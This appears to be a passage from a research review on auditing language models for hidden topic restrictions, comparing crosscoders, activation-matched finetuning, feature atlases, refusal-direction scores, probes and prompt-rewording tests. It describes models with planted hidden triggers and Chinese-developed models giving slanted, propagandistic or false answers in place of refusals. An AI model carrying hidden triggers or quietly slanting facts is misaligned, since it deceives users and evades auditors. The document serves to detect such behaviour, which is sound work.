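| South China Sea | 1 of 5 |

The broad feature is found reliably, but listing refused topics requires the specific ones. If a run has a one in three chance of finding a feature, three independent runs would still miss it 30% of the time. Extra runs are also expensive, because explaining the features took about 500,000 requests to Claude per experiment, whereas the crawler was limited to 1,000 prompts on Tulu-3. Auditors could save money by explaining only the exclusive features, which make up a tenth of the dictionary.

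The training text also limits what a crosscoder can find. It can learn a feature only if the relevant activations occur often enough to affect the total error. If a subject accounts for one token in ten million, the 100 million tokens contain only about ten examples. The copyright feature was probably easy to learn because the chat logs contained refusals of that kind. Nobody has to name the restricted subjects in advance, but they do have to appear in the text, so rare ones are hard to find for much the same reason as in a random pool of prompts.

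Even a reliable feature does not show where a restriction came from. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether developers trained these behaviours deliberately or the models learned them from their data. Comparing a model with the version it was built from would help answer this, as it did in the crawls of Llama and DeepSeek-R1-70B, but Jiralerspong and Bricken's method worked poorly on such pairs in preliminary experiments.

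### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a different method that can compare a model with a close relative. They run the suspect model and a public model that they assume to be clean on thousands of ordinary prompts, and train the clean model until its activations match those of the suspect model. If the suspect model has a hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger, the clean model has no opportunity to learn it. The two models should then respond similarly to ordinary prompts but differently to prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour.

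For a new prompt x, the mismatch is

s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖

where h_ref and h_sus are the activations of the retrained and suspect models, and Σ adds up the distances over the layers. A second version of the score measures the angle between the activations and ignores their lengths. Both use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The method could therefore pick up a subject on which the model always gives a slanted answer as easily as one on which it refuses.

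Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by average mismatch. They report each group's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. In one test, they trained a Qwen model to answer with quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter did not set off the behaviour, but their z-score was still about 6. An auditor can therefore notice a problem without guessing the exact prompt that triggers it.

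The method ranks subjects from a list written in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompt groups, with instructions to cover a broad range of ordinary requests and no information about any hidden behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues also specified a few groups by hand because those groups were close to known triggers. One of the 518 groups was "china politically sensitive topics", and the researchers do not say whether it was one of those few. Either way, the censorship test checked whether a subject already on the list would rise to the top, so it could not have found one that was missing.

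On Qwen2.5 the subject did rise, but on DeepSeek the result was close to chance:

| z-score | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts, by distance | +4.33 | +1.76 |
| Sensitive prompts, by angle | +5.01 | +0.85 |
| Near misses, by distance | −0.61 | +0.41 |
| Near misses, by angle | −0.25 | −0.27 |

The near misses are prompts on related subjects that should not set off the behaviour. Their low scores for Qwen make it less likely that the model processes everything about China differently, although Haselhorst and colleagues do not describe these prompts. By comparison, the angle-based scores for the eight models with planted triggers ranged from about 7 to 205.

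In an appendix, the China group ranks first of the 518 groups for Qwen. The ranking scores in the main results correspond to second place by distance and seventh by angle, so the appendix and the main results may describe different runs. In either case, an auditor who read the top ten groups would have seen it. For DeepSeek, the China group was in the top 5% (the top 26), but no relevant group reached the top ten. A group ranked at random would have a one in 20 chance of landing in the top 5%, so this is very weak evidence of censorship.

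It is also unclear which Qwen model they tested. One appendix describes both suspects as base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but another names the Qwen suspect as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The details of the experiment fit the second description, with the base model used as the clean model. For DeepSeek they name a base model. If that is correct, a weak result would be unsurprising, because the model had no post-training and the test could not have detected refusals that come from it.

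In a control experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues retrained a Llama 2 base model to match its instruction-tuned version, and the China group scored below average, so not every comparison of this kind produces the Qwen result. They contradict themselves about what the Qwen result shows. They write in one appendix that it gives high confidence in deliberate training, but acknowledge in their limitations that the comparison cannot establish intent. The more cautious reading is right, because Alibaba could have trained the model to avoid these subjects, or the difference could be a side effect of training on answers that already avoided them.

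A high rank shows only that the suspect model processes a group of prompts in a way that the other model did not learn from ordinary conversations. The cause could be a refusal, a slanted answer or extra knowledge, and the auditor has to read the model's answers to find out which. The method is therefore a way to decide which subjects to test first. It needs little enough compute for that, since all the reported experiments together took tens of hours of GPU time.

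For refusal discovery, the ordinary prompts must not include the restricted subject, or the clean model will learn the restriction too and the mismatch will disappear. These prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so the method suits rare subjects better than common ones. The clean model should also be closely related to the suspect model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to audit two altered Qwen models, the altered behaviour still stood out, but far less clearly, and few or none of the relevant groups reached the top ten.

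They also outline a way to avoid relying on a fixed list of subjects. A language model would study the ranking, guess what the hidden behaviour might be, write new prompts to test the guess and repeat the process with the new scores. This would resemble the crawler, except that activations, rather than the tested model's statements about itself, would guide the search. They have not yet tested this method.

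### Reference Feature Atlases

Each new pair of models needs a new crosscoder, with new features to explain. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, reduce this work by training one dictionary, the atlas, on a panel of four models and reusing it. For each new model they fit only a linear map D from the atlas features to the model's activations. Whatever the map fails to rebuild is the remainder

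r = h − Dz

where h is the new model's activation and z is the list of atlas feature strengths for the same text. They train a second, smaller dictionary on r, so its features should describe what the new model does and the panel does not. They built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen2.5, then audited the model that each had left out.

Wu and Che describe audits for refusals and for geopolitical framing, and ran only part of each:

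| Audit | Run | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Find atlas features linked to refusing harmful requests, then steer them | Train a model to refuse one group of people more often, then check whether the audit finds the disparity |
| Geopolitical framing | Compare political and neutral transcripts, then steer the features that differ | Train a model to favour one framing, then check whether the audit finds it |

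The refusal audit used 100 harmful requests and compared the features when the reply began with a refusal and when it began by complying. Strengthening the ten most relevant features raised Mistral's refusals from 28 to 58 and Qwen's from 74 to 98, without causing any refusals on 100 benign requests. The features clearly affect refusal, but the experiment began with requests everyone expects models to refuse, so it did not discover any restricted topics. The proposed version would be more informative because the researchers would know the right answer and could check whether the audit found it.

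The framing audit compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones about institutions. Qwen's remainder contained a cluster of features about emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Mistral's remainder had its own political features, including some about denying protest permits to protect public order. So an unusual political feature is not by itself a sign of Chinese censorship.

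Wu and Che then weakened the Qwen cluster while the model wrote. On one set of 20 prompts, refusals fell from 100% to 64%. On another, the share of answers that favoured law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 prompts on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and cooking hardly changed. These controls show that the model still worked, but prompts about politics in other countries would have been a better test of whether the features are specific to the framing.

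The starting rates of 100% also suggest that the prompts were unusual, since a Qwen2.5 model refused only one of Frank's 16 Chinese-language political questions. Other researchers cannot check how typical the prompts are because Wu and Che withheld them, partly to protect collaborators with ties to countries where the subjects are sensitive.

The result also depends on which models are in the panel. The atlas used to audit Qwen contained only models from Western developers. Wu and Che point out that if the panel had included models more like Qwen, the atlas might have absorbed the same framing, which would then not have appeared in the remainder.

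## Telling a topic ban from an ordinary harm refusal

A list of refused topics doesn't show why the model refused them. It might include fraud, medical advice and Tiananmen Square, which the model probably refuses for different reasons. Fraud has victims, and bad medical advice can injure the person who asks for it. A history of the Tiananmen protests doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so refusing to give one looks like censorship.

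Sorting the list by hand works for clear cases, but many topics are ambiguous. A model might refuse to help organise a protest in Beijing because it was trained to avoid the political topic or because the user could be imprisoned. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that rely on the model's activations or behaviour instead of the auditor's opinion of the topic.

### Scoring a request against the refusal direction

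With an open-weight model, an auditor can check whether a refused request produces activations like those of harmful requests. The auditor first computes a refusal direction r from harmful and harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did. The next step is to run the refused request through the model and measure how closely its activation x points along r:

score = x·r / (‖x‖ ‖r‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between x and r. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the two lengths stops a request from scoring highly just because its activation is large.

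Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and the model refuses two requests, one about fraud with activation x = (4, 3) and one about 1989 with activation x = (4, −3). For fraud, x·r = 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, and dividing by the activation's length of 5 gives a score of 0.96. For 1989, the length is also 5, but x·r = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the score is 0. Similarity to harmful requests could explain the fraud refusal but not the 1989 refusal.

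Real scores are less extreme, so the auditor also needs the scores of some known harmful and harmless prompts for comparison. In this invented example, known harmful prompts average 0.60 and harmless ones 0.05:

| Request | Response | Invented score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords | Refuses | 0.62 | Harm refusal |
| What happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989? | Refuses | 0.08 | Possible topic restriction |
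| How did Victorian poisoners avoid detection? | Answers | 0.50 | Harmless question on a dangerous subject, or a gap in safety training |
| How long should bread dough rise? | Answers | 0.04 | No restriction |

If many requests fall into the third case, where they score highly but the model still answers, the direction may be tracking violent or criminal subjects instead of the model's tendency to refuse.

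In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) used this score to compare whole benchmarks. They suspected that existing tests of social bias rarely trigger refusals and so miss prejudices that a model would express if it answered. They ran 128 prompts from each benchmark through Llama-2-7B and averaged the cosines over all prompts and layers. Their own benchmark, which asks questions such as which nationality is most likely to produce a healthcare scammer, was closer to the refusal direction than any existing one. Consistent with this, the model gave usable answers to only about 20% of their questions until they removed or subtracted the refusal direction.

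An average over a benchmark is too coarse for refusal discovery. If ten prompts in a hundred score 0.6 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.06, which looks harmless. An auditor would need a separate score for each topic. No published crawler appears to rank its topics this way. Such a ranking would be easy to add, because the crawler already has the model write six requests about each term and could average their scores. The ranking would work only on open-weight models, so it could not have sorted the topics found in Claude Haiku 3.5.

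### Harm directions and political subjects

The test depends on political requests scoring low. Frank provides some evidence on this from five open-weight models. For each model, he computed a political direction by comparing 24 prompts on subjects sensitive in China with 24 matched controls. He then computed a harm direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured the cosine between the two directions:

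| Model | Layers 4–6 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B (01.AI) | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |

A cosine of 0.06 means an angle of about 87 degrees, so the political and harm directions are nearly at right angles in four of the five models. At a cosine of 0.05, a political subject that moved an activation 10 units along the political direction would move it only half a unit along the harm direction. The harm score would hardly change, so a detector built only from harmful prompts would miss the subject. In GLM's early layers, the same shift would move the activation 9.3 units along the harm direction, and the detector could flag a question about Tibet as a request for help with a crime.

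The GLM result depends heavily on the choice of political prompts. When Frank used a broader set, the cosine at layer 6 fell from 0.93 to 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30. The harmful prompts also matter. An earlier estimate for Yi was 0.83 with only eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and it fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. That would have prevented the mistake with Yi but not the uncertainty about GLM, where he already had many harmful prompts and the result changed with the political ones.

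A bigger problem is that the political direction is the average activation on sensitive prompts minus the average on controls, whether or not the model refuses either, so it captures a difference in subject rather than in response. Yi refused none of the political prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese, so its political direction can't represent much refusal. The result for Yi shows that the model represents Chinese politics and harmful requests differently, which would be true of most pairs of unrelated subjects. Comparing refused political questions with answered ones would give a more relevant direction, if the model refused enough of them.

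Two directions at right angles can also affect the same behaviour. Frank writes that removing the harm direction from Qwen3-8B removed its political censorship, even though the cosine between the harm and political directions was close to zero. But in his breakdown of 48 responses after removing the harm direction, 35% were still refusals and another 23% evaded the question. These responses come from tests at several strengths, so the weaker settings could account for many of the refusals. However, none of the 96 responses in the corresponding tests of the political direction was a refusal. The harm direction may contribute to political refusals in this model, but it probably isn't their only cause.

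Whether the two kinds of refusal can be separated also varies within one family of models. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, reduced political refusals in three Qwen3 models and checked whether the models still refused 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Harm refusals before | Harm refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
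| 80B, reasoning | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, without reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues' AI judge counted some evasive and pro-government answers as refusals, so the political refusal rates are higher than they would be if it had counted only plain refusals. The researchers suggest that the larger model can represent the two kinds of refusal separately while the smaller ones merge them, but this is a guess based on only three models. Seven other versions of the intervention on the 80B model reduced harm refusals to between 81% and 92%, so the clean separation depended on the version as well as on the model.

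### Refusals that are neither harmful nor political

A refused request with a low harm score may have nothing to do with politics. Models also refuse incomplete requests and tasks beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues did not test political censorship, but the cosines between their refusal directions in Gemma-2-9B show how these cases might look to a harm detector. The table compares each direction with one built from general harmful requests:

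| Kind of refused request | Cosine with the general harm direction |
|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 |
| Professional advice, such as medical or legal advice | 0.51 |
| Questions without a definite answer | 0.31 |
| Tasks the model can't perform | 0.30 |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 0.23 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Fraud would probably score high on a harm test and medical advice in the middle, so no single cut-off would reliably sort both correctly. An incomplete request such as "Translate this paragraph" might score as low as a question about Tiananmen. An auditor could better separate these cases by computing a direction for each ordinary kind of refusal. A refused request that resembled none of these kinds would be a better candidate for a topic restriction than one that only had a low harm score.

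The different directions may still contribute to a common decision to refuse. When Joad and colleagues added any one of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations at the greatest strength they tested, the model refused at least 88% of harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made it refuse. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it was an AI. A common decision could explain how a political direction and a harm direction both influence refusals in Qwen3-8B even though they are at right angles.

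The auditor's choice of harmful prompts also matters. Joad and colleagues built two directions for Gemma from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for each. They removed each direction in turn and ran the model on 227 prompts it normally refused. Removing one direction stopped 1.8% of the refusals, and removing the other stopped 75.8%. A detector built on the weaker direction could give precise-looking scores for something that has almost no effect on whether the model refuses. Before using a direction to sort topics, an auditor should check that removing it stops harm refusals.

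### Why perfect probe accuracy proves nothing here

Another way to look for political restrictions is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. It labels a prompt "sensitive" if the total is above a threshold. Frank's probes separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls with 100% accuracy, in all nine models and at every layer he tested. This accuracy alone may not prove that the models contain a detector for forbidden subjects.

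But the same kind of probe also reached 100% when separating food from technology. Even after Frank shuffled the labels at random, which made "sensitive" meaningless, the probes for Qwen3-8B still reached 100% from layer 3 onwards.

The probe has far more weights than there are training prompts. In a plane, a straight line can split three points into any two groups if they aren't in a line. With four points at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Each extra dimension lets a linear boundary handle one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions it can split up to 4,097 points in any way, barring unlucky arrangements. With 48 prompts, perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore guaranteed in practice for any labels, so it gives no information about them.

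A better test is to train the probe on some topics and test it on another. Frank did this with six topics, including Tibet, Hong Kong and COVID, leaving out each in turn. Accuracy on the left-out topics was between 93.8% and 100% for the eight models, using each model's best layer. He chose that layer after seeing the results, which inflates the accuracy for some models. Across a fixed band of middle layers, GLM-4 averaged 78.8% instead of 94.8%. With shuffled labels, accuracy under cross-validation fell to about 50%, which is chance.

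Success on a new topic shows that the sensitive prompts have something in common, but that may just be the subject of China. The controls were about subjects unrelated to the Chinese Communist Party, so a probe that had only learned to recognise questions about China might do equally well. Adding harmless questions about Chinese food or geography to the controls would help rule this out.

A model can recognise a sensitive subject and still discuss it freely, so even a probe that truly recognised political sensitivity would not show that the model restricts it. The probe scored 99.0% on new topics with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 93.8% with DeepSeek-R1-7B, although human reviewers found propaganda in only 9% of Phi-4-mini's answers to Chinese-language political prompts, compared with 78% of the DeepSeek model's. To find restrictions, it would make more sense to train the probe on refused and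 answered questions about the same subjects, then test whether it predicts refusals on new ones.

### Changing the wording

Auditors can also separate topic bans from harm refusals without looking inside the model. If a model refuses even polite questions about a subject, the subject is probably the cause. If it answers neutral questions and refuses only insults or accusations, the wording is a more likely cause. Frank wrote prompts at four levels, from neutral to provocative, to test this.

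He concludes that Chinese models refuse even plain questions about Tiananmen, while Phi-4-mini refuses only provocative statements, such as one calling Xi Jinping a dictator. His published figures don't support the second claim. Phi-4-mini refused none of the 32 English prompts, which covered all four levels of wording strength. It refused three or four of the 16 Chinese prompts (his tables disagree), but those covered only the two strongest levels, so they can't show whether it would also refuse neutral questions in Chinese. The test is sensible, but it needs prompts at every level in each language.

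Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, removed almost all of each prompt's wording except its topics. They started with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts based on censored tweets and on a collection of questions about China, which they adapted to other countries. GPT-4o extracted each prompt's topics and put them into the question "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" If a model still refused, they counted the refusal as censorship, reasoning that the new question contains no harmful request.

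| Model | Original prompts refused | Topic-only questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |

The 26.7% refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B is unreliable because it excludes the 87% of replies to the topic-only questions that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Only 3.4% of all its replies were refusals. Among the other models, DeepSeek-R1-70B has the highest rate. DeepSeek made it from Llama-3.3-70B, which has the lowest rate. This fits the crawler's finding that the political refusals came from DeepSeek's further training.

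Yadav and colleagues write that most refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B are associated with censorship, but their own measure points the other way. They calculate the fall in the refusal rate as

S = 1 − (topic-only refusal rate / original refusal rate)

For DeepSeek-R1-70B, S = 1 − 11.8/25.8 = 0.54. Removing the wording reduced the refusal rate by 54%, so at most 46% of the original rate could be due to the topic alone.

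The template also asks whether the model can answer questions about a topic, rather than asking one. A model could say yes and then refuse a real question, so the result depends partly on the model's self-knowledge, which the evidence from Blandfort and Pawar gives reason to doubt. A neutral factual question about each topic would avoid this problem. The averages also combine many countries, so a model could refuse every question about one country and still have a low overall refusal rate.

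### Comparing differences

A model might refuse political requests because it is cautious about everything. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tried to separate general caution from political restriction with a difference-in-differences design. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The calculation is

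D = (C_political − C_other) − (A_political − A_other)

where C is the Chinese models' refusal rate and A is the American models'. The first bracket shows how much more often Chinese models refuse political requests than other harmful ones. Subtracting the second bracket allows for the possibility that all models find the political requests more objectionable.

The difference D was 18.4 percentage points, but this is weak evidence of a real difference between the two groups. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese, and about 24% of them gave a difference at least as large. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, reduced D to −0.9 points. The requests were also a poor test for topic bans, because they were about things like rigging elections and planning coups. A model could refuse all of them on ordinary safety grounds and still discuss Tiananmen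 freely.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this problem by using only lawful, peaceful activities, such as organising a petition. They wrote 72 requests and set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The overall refusal rates in English were:

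| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The similar rates for foreign and invented places show that the Chinese models were not simply reacting to an unfamiliar setting. Liu and colleagues don't calculate a difference-in-differences for this experiment, but their rates are enough to do so:

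D = (86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 62.1 − 22.9 = 39.2 percentage points

The first subtraction removes the Chinese models' general tendency to refuse help with political organising. The second removes the extra refusals about China that American models also show, perhaps because organisers there face more danger. About 39 points remain, which is good evidence that users' safety doesn't explain the whole gap, unless it affects Chinese models' refusals much more than American models'.

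The exact figure is less reliable. The American models refused nothing in the foreign setting, so their rate could not fall any lower, and comparing ratios would give a different impression. The Chinese models refused about 3.6 times as often for China as for a foreign democracy, while the American models went from zero to 23%. The experiment also can't show whether the restriction is in the models' parameters, because Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' content filters as refusals. When they repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and a foreign democracy shrank by about 42 points, and the models more often deflected the request without refusing it.

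In the same experiment, the Chinese models refused 41.7% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, and 53.7% of requests to organise support for one, averaged over the three settings. The restriction apparently depended more on organising than on criticism. A general tendency to refuse organising requests does not explain this, since the equivalent increase for non-political activities was only 8 points. An auditor who found these refusals with a crawler might label the topic "criticism of the government" and miss the role of organising.

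### Was the restriction intended?

If a model treats China differently, that does not prove its developer intended it to, because restrictions can spread beyond the training examples. When Naseh and colleagues trained a model on censored answers about Taiwan, it also censored other subjects.

Chinese models refuse plain criticism as well as organising, and Liu and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the models can't tell the two apart. They asked the four models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three completed the task and correctly labelled 95.2% of the plain criticism as not involving organising, so these three can make the distinction even though their refusals don't follow it closely. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify 62 of the 432 items.

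That leaves three explanations, which Liu and colleagues can't tell apart with their data. Developers may have chosen a broad ban because they face a worse penalty for allowing too much than for refusing too much. Safety training on related harms may have spread to political requests. The models may also have learned from text that was already censored. Only the first is clearly a decision to restrict criticism.

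China's national standard for generative AI services is good evidence that providers have a reason to make some refusals deliberate. A provider that follows the standard's reference methods has to decide which questions its model should refuse and which it should answer, then test the model on both question banks.

The requirement is much weaker evidence about any one refusal. Providers write their own questions and may leave some subjects to filters, so the requirement doesn't show whether a provider trained its model to refuse a particular subject. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B also came out months before the standard took effect in November 2025, so the standard alone can't explain their behaviour. However, Liu and colleagues note that rules from 2023 already required providers to restrict content that threatened state power, national unity or social stability.

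The bank of questions to answer could be as informative as the bank of questions to refuse. If a model refused a harmless question about Chinese history that its provider had listed as one to answer, the refusal would almost certainly be a mistake. If it refused a question from the refusal bank but answered close variants, deliberate training would be more likely, although a keyword filter on a commercial service could produce the same pattern. Testing a downloaded copy of the model would rule out the filter. Outsiders can't run either test without the provider's question banks, and for most models the fine-tuning data that could show whether a refusal was deliberate is also private.

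## Restrictions that produce slanted or false answers instead of refusals

A model can also answer questions about a restricted subject but leave out important facts or replace them with an official account. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls refusals "hard censorship" and selective omissions "soft censorship". Many studies measure only hard censorship. Yadav and colleagues, for example, explicitly excluded soft censorship from their test.

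Slanted answers may do more harm than refusals because they are harder to notice. Someone who gets a refusal knows that information is missing and can look elsewhere. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that said a picture of a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue showed a "military parade". A user who didn't recognise the picture would have no reason to doubt the answer.

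Refusal discovery would do worst on a model that almost always slants its answers instead of refusing. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, the full-size DeepSeek-R1 refused only 2.7% of the prompts it censored. At that rate, a term would pass the crawler's refusal check about once in 2,700 tests, even if the model censored every answer.

Removing a model's refusals may leave the slant in its answers. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, argue that Western testers have mistaken Chinese information control for simply withholding information. The Communist Party also practises "information guidance", shaping public opinion by choosing what people are told. Colville and colleagues report that versions of DeepSeek altered to stop refusing still gave guided answers. Their study is qualitative, so it can't show how often this happens.

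### Four models' answers in Chinese

The best evidence for the objection comes from Frank's comparison of four models' answers to Chinese-language prompts. The prompts were accusatory or provocative and covered eight subjects, including Tiananmen and Tibet. Human reviewers sorted the answers into these categories, and one answer could belong to several:

| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused | Wrong facts |
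|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Ranking these models by number of refusals would put them in almost the reverse order of how censored they are. GLM-4 was by far the most accurate but would look the most censored, while Qwen2.5 would look uncensored even though nearly all its answers followed the Party's account.

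The percentages are rough because each model's 32 answers seem to be 16 prompts answered twice, once normally and once after a control intervention that changed nothing. Still, the difference between 94% and 0% is much too large to be chance. A second reviewer agreed well with the first about propaganda, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded more than half the time, so evasive answers to provocative questions aren't necessarily a sign of Chinese political training.

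The balance between refusals and other responses also depends on the language. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on political organising, the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their Chinese-language political answers and 2% of their English ones. They typically deflected by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate the restriction more in Chinese than in English.

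CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures slant by checking how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. Answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. The method works whether the model refuses or answers, but people must write the questions and talking points first, so it can't discover topics they didn't think of.

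### Refusals and slant in successive Qwen models

Frank's evidence that slanted answers are replacing refusals comes from the same 16 prompts. He gave them to four Qwen models and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (repeats Party talking points and denies established facts). The averages leave out refusals:

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
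| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The increase in slant from 4.83 to 5.00 is tiny, since Qwen3-8B scored 58 of a possible 60 points on the 12 prompts it answered. The fall in refusals is more noticeable, but it could also be chance. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B were equally likely to refuse, all four refusals would come from Qwen3-8B about 5% of the time. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that Gemini marked as similar to refusals, so its refusal count could reasonably be two. The Qwen3.5 models can apparently give very slanted answers while rarely refusing, but these results don't establish a trend.

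The scores also depend on a single AI judge, Gemini, and Frank did not check the scores of 5.00 against human ratings. On 96 other responses, Gemini and a human reviewer chose the same one of eight categories only 54% of the time, although they agreed 87.5% of the time on three broader categories. Gemini labelled 43 responses as evasion in the Party's favour, and the human agreed on 14 of them. Those responses came from models with altered activations, and some were garbled, so ordinary answers may be easier to judge. Gemini's average scores rank the four models in the previous table in the same order as the human propaganda rates do. The judge therefore seems good enough to separate Qwen2.5 from GLM-4, but not to distinguish a score of 4.83 from 5.00.

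Yang and colleagues provide much larger samples. They gave nine models that can process images pictures of sensitive subjects, and in some tests just the subject's name, in Chinese and English. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response refused and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's narrative. Four of the models were successive Qwen releases, with 2,412 responses each:

| Model | Refusals | Slanted answers |
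|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The increase in slanted answers is too large for small samples to explain. By the end, the models were far more likely to give a slanted answer than to refuse. Across the whole study, a simple refusal detector caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of slanted answers.

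The cause of the increase is less clear. A model can slant its description of a picture only if it recognises the subject, so newer models may give more slanted answers partly because they recognise more pictures. The typical response also grew from about 200 to 800 characters, which leaves more room for a slanted statement. Comparing only pictures that all four models can identify, and limiting response length, would test both explanations. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in size and architecture, and that four releases are too few to test the trend reliably.

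### How often Qwen3 models gave false answers

Casademunt and colleagues measured false answers by comparing the model's answers with lists of facts. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 candidate questions on 12 subjects chosen in advance, including the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers took the 100 questions with the lowest average scores and used ten to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

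To build the lists of facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and GPT-5.2 split the answers into separate claims. They merged duplicates, checked the remaining claims with Gemini 3 Flash, and kept those that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. Gemini then marked each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted in each of the tested model's answers. With reasoning switched on for the Chinese models, the results were:

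| Model | Responses that contradicted a fact | Refusals | Facts mentioned per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 36.6% | 7.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.8% | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.6% | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.8% | 19.0% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini has an advantage because the facts came from its own answers. Even so, it left out 18% of them in a typical response, so an omission is not necessarily a sign of censorship.

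Casademunt and colleagues selected questions in a way that raised the rate of falsehoods and lowered the rate of refusals. GPT-4.1 scored false answers near 0, refusals at 50 and true answers up to 100. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would therefore average 50, while one it answered falsely three times and truthfully twice would average about 40 and be chosen first. The researchers preferred such questions to ones the model always refused because an occasional true answer shows that the model knows the facts. They also told GPT-5.2 to refer to sensitive subjects indirectly, since naming them was likely to trigger refusals.

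The figures for Qwen3-32B come from roughly the worst tenth of the questions, by a measure that counts a falsehood as worse than a refusal, so they don't estimate how often the model misleads people or refuses to answer on these 12 subjects. They do show that there are many questions on which a refusal check would miss most of the problem.

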